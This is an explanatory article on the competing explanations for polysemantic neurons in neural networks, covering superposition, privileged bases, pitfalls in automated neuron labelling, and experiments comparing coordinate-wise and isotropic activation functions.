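# Why neurons are polysemantic: the competing explanations and the evidence

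## What a polysemantic neuron is and what could cause it

A polysemantic neuron is a neuron in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons occur in networks that classify images and in ones that process text. They make it harder to understand a network by working out what each neuron detects. Researchers have proposed several quite different explanations for them.

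### Neurons, activations and features

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. In a typical layer, each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5 receives 1 and 0.3, its activation is 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2. If it receives 0 and 0.3, the total is −0.8, so its activation is zero. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network does its task well, and nobody assigns a role to any particular neuron.

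A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each input. Together, these activations form a vector in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space, in which each neuron is one axis. The number of neurons in a layer is called its width.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge, a floppy ear or the fact that a text is in French. The term is hard to define more precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. It rejects "any function of the input" as too broad, because a mixture like "cat plus car" would count as a feature, and "any property that humans understand" as too narrow, because a protein-folding network might discover a chemical structure that no human knows about. It tentatively adopts a third definition, which it acknowledges is slightly circular: features are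 properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This difficulty also affects polysemanticity, because whether a neuron mixes features depends on what counts as one feature.

Most work on the subject also assumes that a network represents each feature as a fixed direction in activation space. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8). A text in which that feature has the value 2 then adds (1.2, 1.6) to the activations. The full activation vector is the sum of the contributions from all features, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are the feature values and W₁, W₂, … are their directions. The best-known evidence for this assumption comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Under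 this assumption, a neuron detects exactly one feature when that feature's direction lies along the neuron's axis and no other feature's direction has a component along it.

### Two observed cases

The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The evidence comes from feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image's pixels step by step to increase a chosen neuron's activation. For this neuron, it produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle trait that all of them share. Olah and colleagues therefore rejected the explanation that the neuron detects a hidden common trait, such as the two round shapes side by side in both a cat's face and a car's front.

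"Polysemantic" describes neurons that respond to unrelated things. Neurons that respond to several cases of one thing are called "multifaceted" and are less puzzling. For example, InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either left or right.

Examples from text models are, if anything, starker. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. It is hard to think of a property that these four share and other text lacks.

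Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider one at a time.

Polysemantic neurons are common but not universal. Elhage and colleagues reported that clean and mixed neurons often sit in the same layer, that the share of mixed neurons in InceptionV1 grows with depth, and that clean neurons seem rare in large language models. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* states that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found polysemantic ones. Newer models have them too. *NeuronScope* (2026) proposes a way to explain such neurons, tests it on three open language models, and treats neurons with several distinct patterns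 as normal. Some of the apparent mixing may come from how researchers label neurons, but that would not easily explain the cat and car neuron.

### Where the terms come from

Multifaceted neurons appeared in the literature first. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied a variant of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They clustered the images that most activated a neuron, then started a separate visualization from the average image of each cluster. For the output neuron "grocery store", the visualizations showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a storefront seen from the parking lot, which are all facets of one class. The results for hidden neurons were odder. One neuron's visualization looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks.

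Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might describe this neuron best, but allowed that it might be a true amalgam or that their clusters were impure. Two further visualization methods did not settle the question. Whether the neuron is monosemantic depends on how we define a feature. It is monosemantic if "something underwater" is one feature, but if the network has separate features for turtles and divers, it is polysemantic, or at least multifaceted in a way that borders on polysemantic.

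The arithmetic of superposition came from work on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector for a word with several senses is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors those senses would have had as separate words, with each weight equal to that sense's share of the occurrences. If 60% of the uses of "tie" were about clothing and 40% about sport, its vector would be roughly 0.6 times the vector for the clothing sense plus 0.4 times the vector for the sport sense.

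They tested this by picking two unrelated words, replacing both with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and training a vector for it. Across ten such pairs, the trained vectors matched the predicted sums with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. They then broke their 300-dimensional embeddings down into about 2,000 recurring directions, using at most five for each word. At most 300 directions in such a space can be at right angles to each other, so many of the 2,000 had to overlap. This work wasn't about neurons, since the axes of a word embedding are no more special than any other directions, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern notion of superposition to it and to a study of embeddings by Goh.

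*Feature Visualization* (2017) showed the cat and car neuron, which responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. The paper concluded that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads its car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of forming the purer car detector they expected. They called this "superposition" and proposed that it saves neurons, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

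The network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, which is good evidence against the simple explanation that it mixes them because it cannot separate them. The evidence that it mixes them because it has too few neurons is weaker. A car feature would also be spread over many neurons if the network had written it along some arbitrary direction, even with more neurons than it needed.

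The meaning of "superposition" has narrowed since *Zoom In*, which used it for a feature spread across neurons that also detect other things. Elhage and colleagues used it for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions, and most later work uses their definition.

### Two features, then five, in a plane

A layer with two neurons is enough to show why the narrower meaning matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three arrangements of feature directions in a plane.

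Two neurons could represent two features, "French" and "recipe", each either absent (0) or present (1). If French has the direction (1, 0) and recipe has the direction (0, 1), then a French news story gives the activations (1, 0), an English recipe gives (0, 1), and a French recipe gives (1, 1). Each neuron responds to only one feature, so both are monosemantic.

Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns French into (0.71, 0.71) and recipe into (−0.71, 0.71). The activations are then (0.71, 0.71) for the French news story, (−0.71, 0.71) for the English recipe and (0, 1.41) for the French recipe. Neuron 2 is now active for both French text and recipes, which are unrelated. Neuron 1 goes up for French, down for recipes, and stays at zero for a French recipe. Anyone inspecting these neurons one by one would call both polysemantic.

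Yet the layer has lost nothing. The two directions are still at right angles, so a later layer can recover the French feature exactly by adding 0.71 times each activation. For the French recipe that gives 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. For the English recipe it gives −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Rotating the axes back restores the original tidy code. (A ReLU would cut the −0.71 to zero, which is one reason why layers with such functions may not tolerate every rotation.)

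Adding three more features, "dialogue", "poem" and "citation", gives five directions, which form a pentagon when spaced 72 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction.

| Feature | Direction (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Reading when only French is present | Reading when French and dialogue are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.19 |
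| Recipe | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Dialogue | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Poem | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Citation | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only French is present, its reading is 1, but the readings for recipe and citation are 0.31 even though neither is present. This error is called interference, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove it. But when French and dialogue occur together, only the reading for recipe, which is absent, exceeds that threshold, and both features that are present are missed. The pentagon therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. Rotating the two axes also can't give each of the five features its own axis.

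Looking at neuron 2 alone, we can't distinguish the rotated code from the pentagon. The neuron is active for French and recipes in the rotated code and for recipes and dialogue in the pentagon, so in both cases it looks like a small version of the cat and car neuron. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know the feature directions, which nobody knows in advance in a trained network.

Elhage and colleagues turned this into a formal test using a matrix W whose columns are the feature directions. A code has no superposition if WᵀW, which holds the inner product of every pair of directions, is invertible. For the rotated code, WᵀW is the identity matrix, so there is no superposition. For the pentagon, it is a five-by-five matrix of rank two, which has no inverse. Shi and colleagues use a slightly different criterion, under which features are in superposition if their directions overlap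 and a single decoder can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. The two criteria agree on the rotated code and the pentagon. They differ on two features at an angle of 60 degrees in a plane, which overlap but can still be recovered perfectly. Only Shi and colleagues' criterion counts this as superposition. The difference rarely matters for what follows, where the important case is a layer with more features than dimensions.

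### An implication that runs one way

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this point with the pigeonhole principle. Every feature the layer represents has to affect at least one neuron, so if each neuron responded to at most one feature, there could not be more features than neurons. This argument shows that some features must share a neuron, but not that those features are unrelated. It would be unsurprising for one neuron to respond to two features as similar as Spanish and Portuguese.

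Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, as the rotated code shows. Elhage and colleagues noted that every neuron in a code can help represent every input, which makes every neuron extremely polysemantic, even when the code has no more features than dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the same warning. It adds that methods built to untangle superposition can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their success is weaker evidence for superposition than it might seem.

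Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. They had hoped each neuron would respond to a single feature, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this result using a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each is followed by a different word. The standard training loss for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word.

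If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both. This doesn't involve superposition, because no later part of the model can tell A from B. Bricken and colleagues note that the effect depends on this loss function and may not occur with squared error.

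### The candidate causes

Setting aside mixtures that exist only in the researcher's labels, the main proposals are these:

- Features may have no reason to line up with neurons, so that training leaves them along arbitrary directions and each neuron picks up a part of several.
- The layer may represent more features than it has neurons, which can pay off when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.
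- The computation may need neurons that respond to combinations, for instance to the sum of two quantities when a later layer has to work out their product.
- Random starting weights or noise during training may put two features on one neuron, and training may never separate them, even with neurons to spare.

In the example with A, B, C and D, the neuron is shared because a rough distinction among the features lowers the loss more than a perfect detector for one of them. This is closest to the third proposal, but it is a separate cause.

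These causes can act together. A layer could represent more features than it has neurons, encode some of them along arbitrary directions, and also have a few neurons that became polysemantic by chance because of the starting weights. The question for any real network is therefore how much each cause contributes, which matters in practice because the remedies differ. Adding neurons would relieve a shortage, but it would not align features with individual neurons if nothing favored that alignment.

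## How much of the mixing comes from the way neurons are read

Some apparent polysemanticity may not be real. A neuron can look mixed only because the person inspecting it has the wrong concepts in mind or is looking at the wrong inputs.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the description "word fragments like 'ab'" is a good predictor of activity in one neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. The texts that activate the neuron strongly include a legal notice to shareholders containing "ABLE", a Linux bug report containing "NOTABUG", an Italian passage about black holes containing "stabilito", and a Russian passage about data sets containing the same two letters in Cyrillic. By topic, these texts are as unrelated as the citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text in the earlier example, so someone comparing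 only their topics could easily mistake the neuron for a polysemantic one.

### Three ways to label a neuron

The most common way to read a neuron is to run many inputs through the network, collect the ten or twenty that activate the neuron most, and look for what they share. Feature visualization, a related method that revealed the cat and car neuron, constructs a strongly activating input instead of searching for one.

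A polysemantic neuron can seem to respond to only one thing if we look only at the excerpts that activate it most. Suppose a neuron's activations are between 4 and 8 on 1,000 French excerpts in a corpus, and between 1 and 3 on 5,000 English recipes. The top twenty excerpts are then all French, so "French" looks like a perfect label, even though five out of six excerpts that activate the neuron are recipes. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, crowdsourced evaluations of neuron labels also typically check only the highest-activating inputs, which makes their results unreliable.

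A second method samples inputs from the whole range of activations. This would reveal the recipes, but weak activations are harder to interpret, since some may be interference that later layers don't use. Activations can also be negative. Choi and colleagues describe a Llama neuron whose most positive activations come from phrases about the east, such as "east coast", and whose most negative ones come from mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest. It isn't obvious whether this neuron represents one feature or two.

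The third method has a language model write the label. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied it to GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 read excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each word or word fragment of other excerpts. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

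### What a low score can mean

GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the model's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%. This share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.71.

Mixing can produce scores below that. If a neuron is fully active for two unrelated triggers, each covering 1% of the text, and silent otherwise, an explanation of only one trigger scores 0.70 and accounts for just under half of the variance. With three such triggers, it scores 0.57 and accounts for about a third.

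But mixing probably doesn't explain most of the low scores. The average score for GPT-2 XL was 0.151, or about 2% of the variance. If GPT-4 had perfectly described one trigger of each neuron and missed the rest, a neuron would need more than forty equally common triggers to score that low. So many of the explanations, or the predictions based on them, must have been poor. OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that, with the neurons unchanged, scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations in light of counterexamples. It also reports that humans still wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

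Choi and colleagues' results show that a neuron's score depends heavily on the description and on the model that uses it to predict activations. For the "ab" neuron, a language model proposed five descriptions, whose scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. Across 100 random Llama neurons, automated descriptions averaged 0.61 when the predicting model was trained for the task and 0.38 when it wasn't. A human expert's descriptions fell from 0.55 to 0.34 with the same change. So a low score shows that a particular description and model predicted the neuron's activations poorly, but not whether the neuron is mixed.

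A high score doesn't establish purity either. In the example with two triggers, the explanation "French text or recipes" would score 1. An explanation can also score high while leaving out some of a neuron's triggers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active on 64% of the sentences written to fit their explanations, and only 50% of the cases in which they were active fitted the explanation. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" but active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

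These tests are strict, because they count any positive activation as a response. But they do expose a weakness in the original scores, which used only five top-activating excerpts and five random ones per neuron. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake. The research group EleutherAI also notes that this kind of scoring favors overly broad explanations.

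### Patterns that look simpler than they are

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the activations of a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can appear to encode one simple concept when they actually encode something far more complex. The same illusion arises for linear combinations of activations, which correspond to other directions in the activation space. So appearing to encode a simple concept doesn't show that a neuron's direction is special, since directions that mix several neurons can appear to do so too.

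Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representation space. If sentences with similar meanings lie close together there, the sentences farthest along almost any direction will often be close to each other and share a theme, whether or not the network uses that direction.

The other source is the choice of corpus, because common text corpora cover only a small part of the sentences that English allows. Someone who used only Wikipedia might give a neuron a single neat label, and someone who used only books might give it a different one. Sampling the whole range of activations wouldn't solve this, because a corpus without recipes can't reveal that a neuron responds to them. The same warning applies to studies that change the activation function and then have people rate neurons by their top examples.

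### Features without a name

Even a perfect sample of a neuron's activity might mislead a reader who lacks the right concept. OpenAI's announcement notes, as a limit of the method, that a neuron could represent a single concept that humans don't understand or have no word for. A neuron that tracks entropy, for example, would respond to a gas heating up and to two gases mixing, which might seem unrelated to someone who has never studied thermodynamics.

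This objection is hard to refute outright, because any list of triggers could in principle be one concept that nobody has thought of. But it is more convincing for some neurons than for others. A real hidden concept should let us predict new cases. For example, if a neuron that responds to heating and mixing gases actually detects entropy, it should also respond to salt dissolving in water, which we couldn't predict from the list alone. The "ab" description passed this kind of test by predicting activity on excerpts that weren't used to write it.

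Nobody has proposed a single concept that covers the neuron's four known triggers (citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean) and predicts a fifth. Each of the four is easy to understand separately, and each helps the network predict the next word, because different words tend to follow each one. Four familiar features are therefore a simpler explanation than one unknown concept that happens to cover exactly those four, though a good enough proposal for that concept would overturn this argument.

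### Regions instead of directions

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, suggested that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. A ReLU neuron is either on or off. For all inputs that switch on the same neurons, a series of ReLU layers just multiplies the input by fixed weights and adds constants. Two neurons in one layer can divide the space of inputs into four regions, one for each combination of on and off. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

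Crossing one boundary normally switches only one neuron on or off, so neighboring polytopes usually transform their inputs in similar ways. Black and colleagues therefore propose that a feature is a group of neighboring polytopes rather than a direction. Their example of a polysemantic neuron, from InceptionV1, responds to dog noses and metal poles. On their account, the two would occupy separate regions that both extend some way along the neuron's axis. The neuron would still respond to both, but this would not show that the network's real units are polysemantic. A polysemantic unit would be a region in which unrelated inputs undergo nearly the same transformation.

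Some of their evidence supports this view. Multiplying a hidden layer's activations for a photo of a cougar by a constant made the network classify the photo as a cheetah, even though the direction of the activations stayed the same. Boundaries were also slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, but only in a trained network.

Their clustering results are weaker evidence. When Black and colleagues grouped nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most groups had a single theme, such as DNA strings. But as they acknowledge, small enough regions should be coherent in any network that treats similar inputs similarly. Shrinking the regions can therefore make almost any polysemanticity disappear by definition. They also found that many directions had one meaning throughout the layer, which suggests that directions often work well enough. They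 were unsure whether the gains of their approach justified its complexity.

Even if the proposal is right, it doesn't explain why dog noses and metal poles share a neuron's axis when the network could have kept them apart.

### Where the scores stand

Recent methods give each neuron several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. It then scores each description by how reliably text written to fit it activates the neuron more than ordinary text does. A score of 0.5 means chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

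On GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for the single descriptions from 2023. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the best of five attempts will usually beat one attempt by luck alone. When the researchers gave neurons other neurons' descriptions, the best of five still averaged 0.65, so the improvement from 0.65 to 0.85 is more meaningful. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best description averaged 0.71, and the average over all five was 0.52, hardly better than chance.

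One neuron that the 2023 work had labeled "possibly monosemantic" received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. This suggests that the neuron is not monosemantic, although the method always makes five clusters and would do so even for a monosemantic neuron.

*NeuronScope* lets the number of meanings vary and revises each description up to five times. The average correlation across the layers of its three models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Even a correlation of 0.66 explains less than half of the variance. The researchers found about 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. They examined only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so these averages may not hold for other neurons.

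The meanings in these counts can also be closely related. A Llama neuron responds to Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman and a few similar places, all American college towns. *NeuronScope* splits it into three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns in general. Most people would call that one feature, or at most a multifaceted one.

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) look for differences inside the network that don't depend on anyone's vocabulary. For each input that strongly activates a neuron, they multiply the activation of every neuron in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to that neuron, which gives its exact contribution. If a neuron responds to dogs, violins and oceans, these inputs should form three clusters with different contributors. But a neuron for dog heads facing left or right might also have two sets of contributors,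 so the method can't by itself distinguish unrelated features from facets of one feature.

### What a study has to measure

To show convincingly that a neuron is polysemantic, a study must sample activations from the neuron's whole range, using text or images varied enough to include its less obvious triggers. It should also report what share of the neuron's activity each trigger causes, since a second meaning that accounts for 40% of the activity matters more than one that accounts for 0.1%.

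To give a single explanation a fair chance, a study also has to test the best unified description of a neuron against the separate ones on new inputs. These should include inputs chosen to fit a description and inputs that activate the neuron without fitting it. Shuffled descriptions and random directions from the same layer are necessary controls, because they show how much coherence the method would find anywhere.

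These measurements can show that a neuron responds to unrelated things. To conclude that the network represents those things as separate features, researchers must also show that the network can distinguish them. For example, they could show that other neurons in the layer respond differently to each and that changing those neurons alters the output as expected. In a related test, Huang and colleagues transferred a neuron's activation from one prompt to another. They found little or no evidence that individual neurons controlled the concepts in their explanations, even when those explanations had scored above 0.8.

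## Activation functions and the special status of neuron axes

If a neuron responds to unrelated things and no better label unifies them, the simplest explanation is that nothing pushed the network to align its features with its neurons. A short derivation proves that, in some layers, a neuron's axis has no special status among the infinitely many possible directions.

### Rotating a layer without changing the network

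In a layer with only linear maps on either side, a matrix A turns the input x into the activations h = Ax, and a matrix B turns these into the output y = Bh. If R is any rotation of the activation space, Rᵀ is the opposite rotation, so RᵀR leaves every vector unchanged. Replacing A with RA and B with BRᵀ changes the activations to Rh, but the output is still BRᵀRAx = BAx.

For example, let R send (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b), a rotation of about 53 degrees. With activations (2, 1) and output weights (3, −1), the output is 6 − 1 = 5. R changes the activations to (0.4, 2.2) and the weights to (2.6, 1.8), and the output is still 1.04 + 3.96 = 5. If "French" had the direction (1, 0) in the original network, it has the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the new one. Both networks give the same output for every input, but only the original has a pure French neuron.

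Elhage and colleagues use this argument for the simplest of their toy models. They also note that word embeddings can undergo any invertible linear map without changing the model's output, as long as the next weights undo it. They call a set of axes "privileged" if something about the model makes them special, and argue that without such axes it makes no sense to ask whether an individual neuron is interpretable.

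Plain gradient descent with normally distributed starting weights doesn't favor any of these equivalent networks over the others, because a rotated start is just as likely as the original one and the gradients rotate along with the weights. Adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations would make training favor some of them. That penalty is 1 for the direction (1, 0) and 1.4 for (0.6, 0.8), whereas a penalty on the sum of squares is 1 for both.

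*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) cites work on when constraints such as requiring nonnegative activations make it optimal for each neuron to respond to a single underlying variable. It also warns that symmetric data may have no preferred set of variables for the neurons to align with.

If nothing favors the neuron axes over other directions, features should lie along arbitrary directions. In a layer of 512 dimensions, an arbitrary direction of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.04 along each axis, so every coordinate contains a little of every feature. Individual coordinates should then be no easier to interpret than random directions. Widening the layer would help if the problem were a shortage of neurons, but it shouldn't help here.

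### What a function on each coordinate changes

The derivation fails once a ReLU acts on each activation separately. For the vector (1, −2), applying the ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by the same R gives (0.6, 0.8). Rotating first gives (2.2, −0.4), which the ReLU turns into (2.2, 0). The two results differ in both direction and length.

The next layer's weights cannot undo the effect of rotating before the ReLU. The vector (0.52, −2.36) rotates to (2.2, −1), which the ReLU also turns into (2.2, 0). Without the rotation, the ReLU gives (1, 0) for the first vector and (0.52, 0) for the second, so a later layer can distinguish them. With the rotation, both become (2.2, 0), and no later layer can tell them apart. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes.

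A few symmetries remain. Swapping two neurons together with their weights doesn't change the network's output, so the order of the neurons is still arbitrary. With tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, flipping the signs of a neuron and its weights doesn't change the output either, and neither operation mixes neurons.

Some nonlinear functions commute with every rotation. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) gives the form a(‖v‖²)v, which multiplies the vector v by a number that depends only on v's length. These functions are called isotropic because they treat all directions alike.

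### Special axes in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, contains both kinds of layer. Its embeddings turn each word fragment into a vector, which starts the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers read from and write to the stream linearly, so the surrounding weights can be adjusted to compensate for any rotation of the whole stream, and the architecture gives its axes no meaning. (In practice the axes do stand out, which *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes to the Adam optimizer.) The same is true of the query and key vectors in a standard attention head, which determine how much one position in a text draws on another. They affect the result only through their inner products, which don't change when both vectors are rotated together.

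An MLP layer, by contrast, multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The nonlinear function makes the neuron axes special.

The rotation argument accounts well for mixed coordinates in embeddings and the residual stream, without assuming a shortage of dimensions or an accident of training. For MLP neurons, it establishes only that alignment is possible, and whether coordinate-wise functions produce it is an empirical question.

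### Moving the special axes

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this on small autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct an image after passing it through a narrow layer. Bird applied tanh along a rotated set of axes instead of the neuron axes. The activation vectors should still gather around the neuron axes if networks inherently tend to use individual neurons, but around the rotated axes if the activation function is responsible.

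To measure this, Bird took two of the special directions and swept a cone through a full turn in the plane containing them. At each angle he calculated the share of activation vectors inside the cone, then repeated this for every pair of directions. In a representative network with 24 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, the share rose and fell in step with the rotated axes, but only after training. In a network with 10 neurons, sweeping between random directions gave no signal, and sweeping between the ordinary neuron axes gave only one small peak. This is good evidence that the neuron axes are special only because people apply the activation function along them.

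The activations did not always gather along the special directions. When Bird used an activation function with evenly spaced special directions, one more than the number of neurons, the activations in his smaller networks gathered between those directions.

Bird also looked for directions with a recognizable meaning. One special direction in a network trained on small color photographs had positive activations for dogs, frogs, cats and cars, among others, and negative ones for airplanes and trucks. He suggests that it detects eyes and also responds to headlights because they look like eyes. This may be right, but he picked the direction by hand, and a polysemantic unit could produce the same pattern, much as one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. Activations can line up with an axis that has no single meaning.

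### Removing the special axes

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, went a step further and compared networks that have special axes with networks that have none. The two activation functions were:

- coordinate-wise tanh: f(x) = (tanh x₁, tanh x₂, …, tanh xₙ)
- isotropic tanh: f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖, which is tanh of the vector's length times its unit direction

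Coordinate-wise tanh and isotropic tanh give the same result along a neuron axis, where both turn (3, 0) into (0.995, 0), but they differ elsewhere. The vector (2.12, 2.12) also has length 3, and coordinate-wise tanh turns it into (0.97, 0.97), which has length 1.37. Isotropic tanh turns it into (0.70, 0.70), which has length 0.995, the same as for any other vector of length 3.

The main experiments used CIFAR, a set of small color photographs of 3,072 numbers each. A linear map with added constants reduced each photograph to 18 activations, or to 24 or 32 in some networks. Up to three blocks followed, each applying the activation function and then another map of the same width. After the activation function was applied once more, a final map reconstructed the 3,072 numbers.

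Bird tried to remove every other source of special axes. He had the networks reconstruct images because a classifier has one output per class, which could make certain axes special. He used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, drew the starting weights from a normal distribution, and added no penalties or normalization layers. He focused on the first narrow layer, which comes before any activation function. Any structure there had to come from training, since tanh had not yet limited each activation to between −1 and 1.

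To view an 18-dimensional cloud of activations, Bird used the 153 planes formed by every pair of neuron axes. For each plane, he projected only the activation vectors with at least 75% of their length in that plane. He then overlaid all the projections in one density plot, where horizontal and vertical beams come from vectors dominated by one neuron and diagonal beams come from vectors in which two neurons are about equally active.

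With coordinate-wise tanh, narrow beams formed along the axes or the diagonals and grew sharper over 125 passes through the data, while the plots for isotropic tanh stayed round and fairly smooth. Each plot compared five networks of each kind. The number of points that passed the 75% threshold typically rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 in the coordinate-wise networks, but stayed near 2,000 in the isotropic ones.

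Bird takes this increase to mean that a great majority of the activations had joined the beams, but the count alone doesn't establish that. A vector along one axis lies in all 17 planes that contain the axis and is counted once in each, so 200,000 points could come from as few as 12,000 images.

The method can also produce false clusters. Because the planes overlap along the axes, random fluctuations look stronger there than elsewhere, and Bird found faint axis-aligned clusters even in random data. Pixel values between 0 and 1 can also create false diagonal clusters. He reduced this second problem by standardizing the images, after which the beams were more diffuse but still present. Neither problem can explain the contrast between the two kinds of network, since both problems affect them equally.

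Isotropic networks, especially deeper ones, sometimes formed clusters, but these didn't line up with the neuron axes. The experiments therefore show that clusters tend to form around the neuron axes and diagonals when a coordinate-wise function is present, but not that clustering requires such a function.

### How a later function shapes an earlier layer

An activation function affects the activations it receives as input, because during training the gradient passes backward through the function. The gradient measures how the loss changes with each activation, and backpropagation through a coordinate-wise tanh multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by tanh's slope at that neuron. For input activations of (2, 0.1), the slopes are 0.07 and 0.99. A gradient of (1, 1) therefore becomes (0.07, 0.99), and almost all of the correction goes to the second neuron.

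Isotropic tanh also distorts gradients, but the distortion depends only on the length of the activation vector and the angle between it and the gradient. If both vectors rotate together, the distortion rotates with them. This explains why only the coordinate-wise function can draw activations toward particular axes. It doesn't predict where the clusters will form, which, as Bird acknowledges, depends on the particular function.

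### Leaky ReLU and the pull away from the axes

Bird repeated the comparison with leaky ReLU, which leaves positive activations unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. In his isotropic version, vectors shorter than 1 shrink to a hundredth of their length, and longer ones have 0.99 subtracted from their length. The coordinate-wise function again produced narrow beams, and the isotropic one produced mostly smooth clouds. The beams are therefore less likely to come from a peculiarity of tanh, such as its levelling off for large inputs.

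But in the first narrow layer, standard leaky ReLU nearly always produced beams along a single diagonal, where two neurons are both strongly positive or both strongly negative, and only rarely along the neuron axes. When Bird built versions of leaky ReLU that treat positive and negative activations alike, as tanh does, most of the beams lay along the axes. He concludes that the function's symmetries predict the arrangement better than its exact formula.

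For standard leaky ReLU, he suggests a more specific reason. The function leaves a vector unchanged only if all its coordinates are positive. With 18 neurons, this is one of 262,144 possible sign combinations. Training may move activations toward the boundary of this region because the function treats vectors on either side very differently.

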